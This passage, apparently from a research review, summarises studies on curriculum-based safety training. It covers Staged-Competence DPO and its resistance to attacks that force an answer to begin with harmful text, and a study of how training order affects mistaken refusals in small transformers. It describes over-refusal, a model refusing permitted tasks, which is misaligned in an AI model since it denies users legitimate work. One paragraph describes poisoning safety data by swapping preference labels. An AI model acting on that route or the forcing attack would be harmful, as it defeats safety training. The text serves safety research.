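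The gains also varied widely. On a larger and noisier dataset, harmful responses fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen3 but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama-3. Models that kept their original safety training gave few harmful responses to begin with, so the curriculum had little to improve.

Qi and colleagues had shown that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer. Kumar and colleagues found that Staged-Competence suppressed unsafe text much more strongly than standard DPO, even well into the answer. This may explain why models trained this way better resisted an attack that forces the answer to begin with harmful text.

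The difficulty score could be a weakness if someone poisoned the safety data. An attacker could swap the labels in some pairs so that the harmful answer counts as the safe one. A model without safety training tends to give harmful answers, so these pairs would get high scores. The curriculum would then put many of them in the first stage and show them more often than average. Kumar and colleagues' data cleaning would probably remove such pairs, but they didn't test the method on poisoned data.

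### One task early, another late

Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) examined whether the order of earlier training affects this. They trained small transformers on two conflicting tasks. The answer is a string's first symbol in one task and its last symbol in the other. Each prompt shows four five-symbol strings with their answers, then a fifth string for the model to answer. The model must infer the task from the four examples.

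In the curriculum, 90% of the early prompts used the copy-last task, and that share fell gradually to 50%, while the control kept it at 50% throughout. All 100 curriculum models learned to solve new prompts from both tasks, compared with 22 of 100 control models.

Bruijns and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that each task needed. They replaced the output of the second attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the prompt, with its average value. In the curriculum models, accuracy fell to 2.1% on the copy-first task but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last. In the control models that had learned both tasks, the same change reduced accuracy on the two tasks to 51.9% and 42.9%. Evidently, the curriculum models used largely separate pathways for the two tasks, while the control models used one pathway for both.

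The separation was incomplete. In another test, the researchers gave the model misleading examples and replaced one internal signal at a time with the same signal from a run with correct examples. In curriculum models, replacing the input to the layer after attention recovered 89% of the lost accuracy on copy-last, but also 55% on copy-first. In control models, it recovered almost none of the lost accuracy on either task.

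Next, they trained the models to refuse one task while continuing to answer the other. The curriculum models rarely refused the wrong task, whereas the control models often did early in this training but later recovered. Across many settings, models with more specialised parts refused the wrong task less often. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer models but only −0.21 in four-layer ones, so the link may be weaker in larger models.

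Training on a constant mixture of 85% one task and 15% the other also reduced mistaken refusals. The models still learned the tasks one after the other, so the order in which a model learns two tasks can matter even when the mixture stays the same throughout training.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to bad data, Bruijns and colleagues trained models on short profiles of invented people, with rules such as "if the name is Alice, the job is builder". The share of rule-breaking profiles rose from 5% to 80% in the curriculum and stayed at 40% in the control, so both included the same total number of them. All the models then trained only on profiles that followed the rules or to which no rule applied.

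After this clean stage, both kinds of model almost always followed the rules when they wrote freely. On prompts designed to test a particular rule, however, the control models gave more probability to rule-breaking answers. A reversed curriculum, which started with 80% rule-breaking profiles and ended with 5%, did about as badly as training with 80% throughout. Before the clean stage, the reversed models had followed the rules better than the curriculum models, so rule-following at that point was a poor guide to how well the final training would work.
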